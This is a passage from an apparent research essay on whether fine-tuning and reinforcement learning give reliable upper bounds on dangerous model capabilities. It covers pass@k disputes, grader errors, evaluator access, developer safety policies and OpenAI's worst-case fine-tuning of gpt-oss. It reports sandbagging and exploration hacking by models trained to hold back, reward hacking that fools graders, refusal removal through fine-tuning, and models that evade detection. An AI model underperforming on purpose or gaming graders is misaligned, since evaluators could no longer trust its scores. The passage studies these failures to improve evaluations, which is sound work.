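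Another remedy is to start with a few demonstrations. Cai and colleagues had models attempt each math problem 256 times to find the edge of their ability. They fine-tuned each model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that edge, then used RL, and ran the whole procedure three times. The share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models. RL without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. In this study, RL reduced the need for demonstrations but didn't remove it.

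A model that could succeed at a task may avoid doing so in training, a problem called exploration hacking that Evan Hubinger warned of. RL worked on most password-locked models, but Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that models trained to hold back could resist it. SFT on good examples quickly recovered the ability in those models. Evaluators who suspect sandbagging therefore shouldn't rely on RL alone if they can get any good examples.

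### How much information a reward carries

A demonstration shows the model a whole answer, which may carry hundreds of bits of information. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit per attempt. If only 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the reward carries about a hundredth of a bit on average, because it is almost always 0.

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (July 2026), Tan, Du and Feng measured how much of this information ends up in the weights. They first measured the most that a LoRA adapter can hold by training adapters to memorize random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits per token, for a total of 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Random sequences have no pattern, so a model can predict one better than chance only if it has stored part of it.

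Adapters on a small model stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. These are lower bounds, since the amounts were still growing slowly when training stopped. Adapters on the layers that process each token separately stored 1.5 times as much as adapters of the same size on the attention layers. On a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, they stored more than four times as much. An evaluator could therefore get a low score even with a large enough adapter if it was in the wrong place.

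Tan and colleagues then compared SFT and GRPO, using identical adapters on that Qwen model. Both methods raised its accuracy at three-digit addition from 77% to about 94%. SFT stored about 193 bits specific to the training examples, while GRPO stored about 57.

The difference was much larger for planted secrets. The researchers added questions, such as what a certain user's code was, whose answers were random numbers the model could not work out. SFT trained the model on the numbers, while in GRPO only the grader had them.

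| Secret | Information in each | Share stored by SFT | Share stored by GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit code | 6.6 bits | 92% | None |
| Eight-digit identifier | 26.4 bits | 60% | None |

With GRPO, the model could learn a secret only by guessing it. For the two-digit codes that appeared most often in training, it made 1,536 attempts at each and got at most 10 right. It never guessed an eight-digit identifier. The adapter's capacity wasn't the limit, since at two bits per parameter it could hold more than 4 million bits, and all the two-digit codes together came to about 120.

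The result matters for any dangerous task that depends on a specific fact the model doesn't know. RL alone may leave the score low, but an actor who has the fact can train it into the model or put it in the prompt.

In the addition task, the model already gave the right answer most of the time and GRPO stored some of those answers, so the result doesn't imply that RL stores nothing. It also leaves open whether RL can teach a skill. A random code has to be guessed all at once, but a skill may have parts that the model already gets right and can improve one by one. The experiment covered only one small model, two artificial tasks and a short training run.

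### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether RL can teach a model a skill. Most of the experiments use math or programming problems with automatic graders, a setting called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Researchers compare the models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, and pass@256 roughly measures what it can do at all.

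*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL on math, programming and questions about images. With one attempt, the RL-trained models did better, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models overtook them. On one math test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The original models also assigned high probability to the RL-trained models' solutions, which suggests that they could have produced those solutions themselves. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model find its existing solutions more often and gives it no new ones. Training on solutions from a stronger model did raise the success rate at every number of attempts (the pass@k curve), so the original model could learn more than it had from RL.

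An invented test with two problems shows how pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions.

| | Chance of solving problem 1 | Chance of solving problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 2% | 16% | Almost 100% |
| After RL | 80% | 0.01% | 40% | 51% |

Chen and colleagues reply that an average like this can hide real gains. They followed the problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of them early in RL, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. Most of this loss came from training too long on problems the model could already solve. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the data, pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts,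 pass@256 on the harder tests ended above the original model's.

This is good evidence that RL can add something even when the average falls. It is weaker evidence that RL creates entirely new abilities, because a model that solves a problem 1 time in 500 will still fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. The model may already have been able to solve some of the "unsolvable" problems, but only rarely.

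Other replies come from longer training on less familiar tasks. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, cite experiments in which prolonged RL widened the range of artificial reasoning problems that models could solve, and others in which new strategies appeared on extremely hard tasks after a long delay. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL creates complex abilities by improving their component skills. This is plausible because errors compound over many steps. If a task takes ten steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it completes the task about 6 times in a million. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes the task about 60% of the time. RL has only made existing skills more reliable, but to someone concerned with the whole task, the ability is new. The model needs a way to practice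 the steps, though, because at first it would almost never be rewarded for the whole task.

Studies of the models' internals don't settle the matter either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in RL and active by the end. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that RL training mostly amplifies lines of reasoning that were already dominant in its earliest stages.

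Nguyen and colleagues try to reconcile the two sides. In their account, a model relies on what it learned in pretraining, so RL improves it quickly on easy problems and slowly on hard ones. Long training on hard problems extends its abilities but also makes it forget how to solve easy ones. In math, which the model already knows well, the forgetting can outweigh the gains. On unfamiliar tasks, the model has little to forget, so the gains are visible. The account fits the conflicting results, though its most controlled evidence comes from small networks that recognize images such as handwritten digits. Nguyen and colleagues still describe the question as open, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the dispute fundamental and unresolved.

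For now, it is safest to assume that ordinary RL runs on familiar tasks mostly make existing abilities more reliable, and that longer runs on unfamiliar tasks can sometimes teach new ones. This second case matters for dangerous tasks because they are more likely to be unfamiliar.

### What each answer means for an upper bound

Even if RL only makes existing abilities reliable, and so adds nothing that a prompt couldn't reach, a score after RL can easily be too low for the prompting claim. This is because the best prompting score, P, includes scaffolds that make repeated attempts. An attacker who can see whether a break-in worked could run the original model 256 times and use the one success. Yue and colleagues tested six RL algorithms, and with every one the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256, which is too large a gap for a margin of 10 or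 15 points to cover. Evaluators should allow as many attempts as the actor could make, test the model both before and after RL, and keep the higher score.

On this view, a model's performance after RL is not an upper bound on what an actor could get from it by training it another way. Training the same model on a stronger model's solutions might give it new abilities, as it did in Yue and colleagues' comparison.

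If RL does add abilities, the score depends on how long training lasts. As with demonstrations, the bound on prompting becomes looser, and the margin for the actor claim has to cover the difference between the evaluators' computing budget and the actor's. A learning curve that starts flat would again prove little, because some reported gains came only after a long delay.

Evaluators can test what reinforcement learning does on their own task without resolving the general dispute. If pass@1 rises toward the original model's pass@256 while pass@256 stays the same, the training is probably making the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. If the trained model solves problems that the original failed thousands of times, the training has extended what the model can do, and a longer run might extend it further.

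### What the grader has to recognize

All of this assumes that the rewards are correct. A program can check a math answer, run tests on code, or check whether a model has copied a hidden file from a practice network. It can't check whether a written plan for making a pathogen would work, and testing the plan in a laboratory would be dangerous and slow. Evaluators then have to rely on experts or another model, which brings back the problem of weak labels. Even careful, trained annotators make many mistakes. According to *DeepSeekMath*, about 20% of their labels are wrong in PRM800K, a dataset of human judgments on the steps of math solutions.

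The rarer success is, the more accurate the grader has to be. If a model succeeds in 1 attempt out of 1,000 and the grader passes 1 failure in 100, then in 1,000 attempts the grader rewards about one success and ten failures. About 90% of the rewards therefore reinforce the wrong behavior. For most rewards to go to successes, the grader has to pass failures less often than the model succeeds.

Training then makes the behavior that earned those false rewards more common. If the grader gives higher scores to long, confident plans, the model will learn to write them, and its score will rise even if the plans don't work. Researchers call this reward hacking. It can happen without the model intending to deceive, because RL reinforces any output that gets a high score.

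Milder flaws can also distort a score. A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and a grader that checks only the answer will reward it. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest competition problems that their models had answered correctly. The RL-trained model had at least one solution with sound reasoning for only four of six problems. Graders may also reward the layout of an answer. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any marked box, the original model's scores rose on every test, so some of the usual gain from RL comes from learning where to put the answer.

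A grader can also make the opposite mistake and reject a real success, such as an attack by a route the grader's designers hadn't foreseen. The model then gets no reward for what may be its best strategy, and training can push it toward worse ones. The final score will be too low, and reviewing the attempts that passed won't reveal why.

An inflated score errs on the side of caution as an upper bound, but a score corrected after training may be too low. Suppose a model reaches 70 by exploiting the grader, and experts who check its work find that it deserves 20. The 20 isn't an upper bound, because the model learned to fool the grader and may never have practiced the real task. The evaluators have to repair the grader and train the original model again.

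## Who can run the fine-tuning, and who does?

Evaluators can repair a grader and retrain the model only if they have permission to train it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so outside evaluators depend on the access the developer grants, which has rarely included fine-tuning. Developers can train their own models on dangerous tasks, but they have published little evidence that they do.

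### What each level of access can support

An evaluator who can't train the model has no F, only S, the best score they found by prompting and scaffolding. P may be far above S. The table shows what each level of access adds. The actor claim here is about actors who can train the model, since the prompting claim is enough for those who can only send prompts.

| Access | Support for the prompting claim | Support for the actor claim | What stays unknown |
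|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Weak | None | Whether refusals, filters or sandbagging lowered the score |
| Output probabilities | Slightly better, for questions with known answers | None | The same, plus any right answers the evaluator didn't check |
| Helpful-only version | Fair, if sandbagging is unlikely | None | What training on the task would add |
| Restricted fine-tuning service | Good, for tasks the service accepts | Only for customers of the same service | What other data or training methods would add |
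| Training that the developer runs at the evaluator's request | Good | Good, if the budget matches the actor's | Whether the developer chose good settings |
| Full weights | Good | Good, if skill and budget match the actor's | What a better method would find |

"Good" in this table assumes enough data and a reliable grader, so the problems of the earlier sections remain even with full weights.

Evaluators usually describe their access as *black-box* (queries only), *grey-box* (a partial view of the model's internals) or *white-box* (full access), but these labels don't reliably show whether an evaluator could train the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) classifies fine-tuning as white-box access, or as "de facto" white-box access if the evaluator can run any process on the model but can't copy it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier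 AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) classifies fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. It reserves white-box for evaluators who can also choose the loss function, the formula for the error that training reduces, and classifies queries to a helpful-only version as black-box.

Output probabilities are most useful for finding rare successes. Suppose the right answer is 20 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 1/2. The model will produce that answer about once in a million attempts (0.5²⁰). An evaluator who samples a few thousand answers will almost certainly miss it, but if the developer's service reports the probability of any text the evaluator submits, a single query will show how likely the answer is. However, the evaluator has to know the answer in advance, and a hacking exercise may have thousands of acceptable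 solutions.

Using a helpful-only version of the model removes refusals, but the developer has trained that version to comply, not to do the task well. The sandbagging models in the auditing game kept underperforming after such training.

Some developers sell fine-tuning to customers. Casper and colleagues mention OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5, and Charnock and colleagues mention one for GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure. An evaluator who uses such a service has the same access as any other customer. If the service rejects training data about weapons, the evaluator can train only on a proxy task, and the score won't measure what a customer could do with dangerous data that gets past the filter.

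The developer can also run the training, using data and graders that the evaluator supplies. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors get complete access to a mock model and mock data, build their tests there, and submit them for the developer to run on the real model. Having the developer run the training could produce a higher score than handing over the weights, because the developer already has fine-tuning code and settings, which can take weeks or months to get right. Greenblatt and colleagues had the weights of their models but never got PPO to work well. However, the evaluator has to trust the developer to train the model as hard as it would for a product. Asking for the learning curves and the results of every run would make a half-hearted attempt easier to spot.

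### The case for letting outsiders train

Outside researchers lost much of their access when developers stopped releasing their best models openly. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examines what access those researchers need for safety work. It distinguishes between sampling a model's answers, inspecting its internals, fine-tuning it and modifying it. A developer can allow some of these through a controlled interface without releasing the weights.

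Casper and colleagues argue that queries can reveal a failure but can't establish that none exists, because evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Developers use fine-tuning to suppress harmful abilities, but further fine-tuning on a few examples can bring them back. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model can therefore search for dormant abilities directly. Such abilities matter most if the developer releases the weights or sells fine-tuning, or if somebody steals the weights. Later experiments by Che, Casper and others support the argument, since a few steps of training recovered knowledge that the best prompt attacks had missed.

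*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access, the ability to query a model, as the minimum for any audit and lists its advantages. Auditors test the system that people actually use, so their results reflect how it behaves in practice. They can apply the same method to any model, and the developer takes fewer risks. The paper does not settle when auditors need more than black-box access.

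Querying a helpful-only version of the model and adding a wide margin may be enough to set an upper bound if the developer keeps the weights secure, doesn't sell fine-tuning, and has good reason to think the model isn't sandbagging.

Developers' main objection is security. Charnock and colleagues describe several ways in which deeper access could go wrong:

- An evaluator's training data, or their notes on getting past safeguards, could leak and help an attacker.
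- A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version in a cyberattack.
- Output probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, which competitors would like to know.

They think that developers can manage most of these risks with temporary accounts, activity logs, confidentiality agreements and similar measures from other industries. Some technical solutions are less mature. For example, secure enclaves let an outsider run computations on a model without seeing it, but they still require every party to be online at the same time.

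Casper and colleagues suggest hosting auditors on the developer's premises and compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. They add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers.

The security objection is weakest when the developer runs the training, because the weights never leave its servers and the evaluator needs to see only scores and a sample of answers. A separate, legitimate objection is that the training still takes computing and staff time.

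Proposals from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern how to organize access. A forum post, *Model access for third-parties*, calls for "model access parity" between a developer's employees and outside safety researchers. Applied to evaluations, parity would let outsiders request any training run that the developer's staff could start. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defense and security institute RUSI, covers the risks of giving evaluation companies and independent researchers access to closed models, but doesn't focus on which tests they should run.

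Charnock and colleagues tie access most closely to the decision at stake. They propose black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for models with a significant jump in capability, and white-box access for models with a step change in capability or when the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation. White-box access would therefore apply when a developer releases a model because its fine-tuned score was low.

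### What developers promise

OpenAI made the clearest early commitment to task-specific fine-tuning. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, it said it grouped risks as it did partly because fine-tuning might better elicit a model's abilities. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025) that OpenAI was the only company that had committed to testing versions trained for particular dangerous tasks, and he called this commitment laudable.

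The April 2025 version narrowed the rule to models whose weights OpenAI intends to release. Adler welcomed the update as a whole but objected that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Fortune, 2025). The narrower rule makes sense if outsiders can only prompt a closed model. It doesn't cover cases where somebody steals the weights, or where the model underperforms on purpose and only training would reveal it.

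OpenAI has a separate provision for sandbagging. If a model can sandbag and tends to, OpenAI could respond by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it, or by using "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored without sandbagging. This partly addresses AI Lab Watch's complaint that the policy includes no buffer, but it applies only to sandbagging, and OpenAI doesn't say how to calculate the bound.

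In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework repeats that a single attempt at elicitation gives a lower bound on a model's abilities, and adds that OpenAI will apply "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. The section on these decisions lists expert red-teaming and resource-intensive third-party evaluations as further evidence, but it doesn't mention fine-tuning or specify how large the margins are.

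The same document gives a reason to return to fine-tuning later. At the second of its three tiers for loss of control, a model can reliably avoid detection across many kinds of evaluation. Prompted scores from such a model would mean very little, for the reasons Hubinger gave, so a developer that expects to reach this tier should have a training-based test ready beforehand.

*We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) reports that, under its 2025 policy, Anthropic tested model versions without safety training, on the assumption that an attacker could steal the weights and fine-tune the refusals away. But an attacker with the weights could also train the model on the dangerous task, which these tests don't cover. The tests therefore support the claim about prompting better than the claim about what an actor could do, which is the one this scenario requires.

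Anthropic partly made up for this with a rule that it would treat a model as above a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was far enough below it. It applied this rule to Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy around published Risk Reports. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, covers the selection of external reviewers and the timing and access of their reviews. Anthropic says that since version 3.2 in April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an external review and has had to approve the reviewers. Reviewers can catch bad reasoning in a Risk Report, but they can't work out a fine-tuned score from it if nobody has fine-tuned the model.

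### What developers do, and why

Adler reviewed the companies' public reports and found little evidence that even OpenAI was testing task-specific versions of its models, as it had promised. A commenter who had helped start this kind of testing in 2022 recalled warning colleagues at the time that it would be "worse than useless" without fine-tuning. The colleagues agreed and said fine-tuning would come later, but almost three years on it still wasn't normal practice.

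The comment overstates the case, because a high score from prompting alone is still good evidence of danger. But its criticism of low scores is fair, and developers rely on low scores when they call a model safe.

Another commenter objected that nobody has built the most capable version of a model by the time it is released, since users keep improving scaffolds for years. Adler agreed in general, but replied that companies sometimes already have specialized versions in-house and don't seem to test those either. Testing them would take little extra work, because the training is already done.

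OpenAI's system cards (the reports that accompany its models) show that the company tests a model differently depending on how it is released. It used custom scaffolds to bring out dangerous abilities in *Deep research*, a closed research assistant, and fine-tuned *gpt-oss*, whose weights it published, as an attacker might.

Many published results don't even let outsiders judge how much refusals affect a model's score. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that leading companies rarely test a model both with and without its safeguards. If a company reports only that a model scored 12 with safeguards, readers can't tell whether it would score 15 or 50 without them. The paper also found that results were often too vague to guide policy.

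Developers probably don't do more fine-tuning mainly because of the cost. OpenAI tracks three areas of severe risk. If each area had five tasks, and each task needed two training methods with three runs apiece, one release would require 90 training runs, plus the demonstrations and graders. The company says it now releases models more often, so it needs evaluations it can repeat quickly, with occasional deeper tests to check them.

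This is a good reason not to fine-tune every version, but a weaker reason never to fine-tune, because evaluators can reuse most of the demonstrations and graders on the next model. A developer could fine-tune one model in each generation and use its gain over prompting to set the margin for the others.

Developers can also argue that a helpful-only version of the model is enough. Redwood Research accepted this argument for early 2025 models, but not as a permanent rule.

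A third argument is that the most capable models gain little from fine-tuning because they already follow instructions and perform near their best. Training them to imitate human demonstrations may even make them worse. This is partly true, but reinforcement learning isn't limited by the quality of human demonstrations, and honest models in the auditing game sometimes gained 10 points from training. The argument is also easy to test. A developer whose last three models gained only 2 points each could publish those figures to justify a smaller margin. Without such figures, outsiders have no reason to assume that the gain is small.

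### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The European Union has the most detailed public rules on the subject. Its AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a developer can sign a code of practice to show that it meets them. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimize the risks of missing an ability and of being deceived by the model during the test. It lists fine-tuning as an example method, along with prompt engineering, scaffolds, tools and more computing time for each answer. A signatory could therefore argue that it may choose other methods from the list.

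The second requirement, which is harder to avoid, is that signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in their own risk scenarios. If a scenario includes a group that can fine-tune the model, the signatory must be able to get as much out of the model as that group could, and it's hard to see how it would do that without training.

The Code doesn't specify how capable those misuse actors are. This is a weakness, because a claim about them has no clear meaning without their skill and budget. In another context, the Code's glossary describes non-state outside attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million for one operation. A similar definition for misuse would let evaluators set a training budget and let outsiders check it.

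Under the Code, internal and external evaluation teams must have "adequate access" to the model. Where appropriate, this includes activations, gradients (the calculated directions for changing the weights), raw output scores and the version with the fewest safeguards. The list doesn't include the right to fine-tune, but access must be adequate for evaluations that meet the Code's own standard, which mentions fine-tuning. An evaluator would therefore have a reasonable case for requesting a training run, though the developer could argue that other methods were enough.

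Charnock and colleagues interpret "state of the art" in the Code as corresponding to grey-box access, which in their scheme includes fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. This reading favors the evaluator, and they expect the standards to change.

Teams must also have enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineers to find bugs and refusals that might lower a score. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. Developers may not store or analyze an external evaluator's inputs and outputs without permission. This rule protects secret test questions but could complicate training on the developer's servers, since the developer would have to handle the evaluator's data.

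A signatory can go without external evaluators in only two cases. It can do so if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. It can also do so if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

To use this second exemption, the signatory must show that the new model scores no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. It must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no other difference that would raise the risk. The benchmarks are the weak point, because two models can score the same before fine-tuning and very differently after it, as Snell and colleagues' formula implies. Suppose that both models score at chance on a task when prompted, and that fine-tuning on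 1,024 examples helps only models with a pretraining loss below 2.0, adding 100 points per unit of loss below that threshold. The old model, with a loss of 2.1, gains nothing, while the new one, with a loss of 1.9, gains 10 points. Benchmarks run without fine-tuning would not show this difference. This is one reason signatories would need the "sufficiently wide safety margin" that the Code requires for uncertainty about the comparison.

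### What outside evaluators get

The outside team that tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023 couldn't fine-tune it. In January 2024, Casper and colleagues wrote that, as far as the public knew, voluntary audits of leading closed models had relied mainly on queries. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators still often had only black-box access, sometimes with a view of the model's chain of thought. Neither group counts fine-tuning as part of black-box access.

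Seeing the chain of thought can help an evaluator distinguish a model that refused or held back from one that tried and failed. But it does not provide F, and a reader has to trust that the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

Evaluators often have little time as well as limited access. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Permission to fine-tune would have been of limited use to them, since even 80 working hours weren't enough for the blue team in the auditing game to finish its training. An evaluator with one week would need to have the demonstrations, grader and training code ready on the first day.

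The Code's 20 business days would allow several rounds of training, but the developer may keep changing the model during that time. A score from fine-tuning a version from four weeks before release may therefore be too low for the released version. The evaluator could address this by repeating the best training run on the final version, since repeating a run takes much less time than developing it.

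In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators. Working on site would ease concerns about leaks and give evaluators more time with each model. It would help them estimate an upper bound on a model's capability only if they could start training runs or have the company's staff run them. Otherwise they would know more about the developer's tests but still have no fine-tuned score of their own.

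### Bounds without training access

Evaluators who can't train a model have to estimate what training would have added. A member of the team that tested GPT-4 explained in Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4* that they tried to do this by looking for mistakes that fine-tuning would probably remove, such as invented facts, and correcting them by hand as the model worked. Sometimes they had the model write several options and chose the most promising one. If the model then completed the task, they concluded that training could fix the remaining obstacles.

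This is a sensible way to find out where a model gets stuck, but its accuracy depends on the evaluators' guess about what training can fix. They overestimate the model's capability if they correct a mistake that training wouldn't remove, and underestimate it if they leave alone steps that training would also have improved. Overestimating is the safer error for an upper bound. The method is also slow, since a person has to follow every attempt.

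A wide safety margin is simpler. The evaluator takes the prompted score S, adds g for the gain that fine-tuning would probably bring, and adds the usual margin m because even good fine-tuning can fall short:

A ≤ S + g + m.

Suppose a helpful-only model scores 38 and the danger threshold is 60. If fine-tuning has raised the scores of similar models by up to 15 points, and the margin m is 10, the bound is 38 + 15 + 10 = 63. The developer can't rule out that the model is dangerous, and has to add safeguards or delay the release. If the developer then fine-tunes the model and it reaches only 45, the bound falls to 45 + 10 = 55, which is below the threshold.

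A rule that treats a model as dangerous unless its developer can rule that out therefore gives developers a reason to pay for fine-tuning, because the test can spare them unnecessary restrictions. The rule works only if developers apply it even when doing so is against their interests. There are some signs that they do. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. But because the companies haven't published g or m, outsiders can't tell whether a model that passed did so narrowly or by a wide margin.

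An evaluator can estimate g by fine-tuning several open-weight models on the dangerous task and taking the largest gain. If three models gain 6, 9 and 15 points, g is 15, and the evaluator adds 15 points to the closed model's prompted score. This is better than guessing, but the closed model is usually stronger than the open-weight models and may gain more from the same data. If all three open-weight models still score at chance after training, the evaluator has learned almost nothing about the closed model.

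Stand-ins are more reliable for checking the training method. If the evaluator's demonstrations and settings recover the hidden score of a password-locked open-weight model, the evaluator can give the procedure to the developer and ask for one run on the closed model. This reduces the time the evaluator needs and the access the developer has to give.

The last option is to rely on what the developer reports about its own tests. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three kinds of report: bare assertions about results, descriptions of the methods with sample sizes and confidence intervals, and full reports with transcripts. As an example of an assertion, they mention that OpenAI confirmed to METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

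An assurance like this is useful, but it is very weak evidence for an upper bound, because it would be true even if OpenAI had never fine-tuned the model on METR's tasks. To support an upper bound, a developer would have to state whether it fine-tuned on the task, what data and method it used, how many runs it made, and whether the score was still rising when training stopped. A full report would let outsiders check whether weak demonstrations or a faulty grader caused a low score. But the developer would still have chosen which runs to include, so one more run at an outsider's request, on data the developer hadn't seen before, would be a stronger check than any report, however detailed.

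## Whose fine-tuning sets the limit once the weights are public?

An outsider who wants to fine-tune a closed model has to ask the developer. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune them with any data and any method, without telling anyone. The evaluator's fine-tuned score then has to be an upper bound on what anyone will achieve with those weights for as long as copies exist.

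### What release changes

If a test turns out to be wrong, a developer that has kept its weights private can still watch for misuse, ban users, strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that releasing the weights permanently removes these options, because people can copy the weights and run them on private machines. This rules out Redwood Research's way of keeping a bound current, which is to repeat the tests and respond to a worse result, so the safety margin has to be wide enough on the day of release.

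It also has to allow for the number of people who will try. After release, A is no longer the best score that one stated actor could reach, but the best result of many separate efforts. Suppose that each of n groups has a 1% chance of beating the evaluator's bound and that their results are independent. Then

Pr(at least one group beats the bound) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each group independently has a 1% chance of beating the evaluator's margin, the chance that at least one does is about 10% for 10 groups, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. To keep the overall risk at 5% with 100 groups, the evaluator would need a margin that each group had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of beating. Real groups aren't independent, because they start from the same weights, read the same papers and often fail for the same reasons. The true risk therefore grows more slowly, but a margin chosen for one attacker will still be too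 small for 100.

Most of these groups will mean no harm, but attackers can still use what they publish. A company could train an open model for ordinary security work and publish the result, and an attacker who knows nothing about training could download it. People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. Redwood Research's comparison, in which 100 contractors stand in for lone terrorists, therefore doesn't hold for public weights, because the contractors would also have to match everyone who might publish a better version.

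### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find this limit for gpt-oss before OpenAI released it in August 2025 (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Developers of other recent open models had estimated the danger by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. That rate describes the released version, which an attacker can change.

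The study assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good software for reinforcement learning (RL), the ability to collect data on dangerous tasks, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, since anyone who could would have little need for gpt-oss. The budget is generous because the attacker could spend about as much on fine-tuning alone as it would cost to repeat the larger model's original training run. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that this run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour.

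Wallace and colleagues worked on the larger model and on two areas of risk, biology and hacking. They left out the third area that OpenAI tracks, AI self-improvement, because the model was far from the threshold there and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change that. They first used RL to train the model to stop refusing unsafe prompts. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in each field with the RL software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

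The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model crosses that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which they did not fine-tune.

For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it data from specialists. The table shows its results on the four main tests.

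| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | 20% | Higher | Lower |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | Lower | One point higher |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Lower | Lower |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Lower |

The released model scored about zero on the first test because it refused to answer. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing. The fine-tuned model was still weak at finding errors in lab procedures, even though the researchers had added training data for that skill. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

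For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to exploit a flaw to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The score there rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. The researchers also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. Every model scored 0% unless it received hints. (OpenAI's model card, which used the release version instead of a near-final one, gives a slightly different result: no model solved any range even with hints.)

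Browsing and the removal of refusals had helped in biology but were of little use in hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking itself. It wasted time on slow commands, had trouble with its tools, or gave up on a promising approach and guessed.

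Wallace and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, and having it propose several next steps and choose the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

Repeated attempts were more promising. Because a model often fails the same way twice, the researchers adjusted the usual formula for independent attempts to

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

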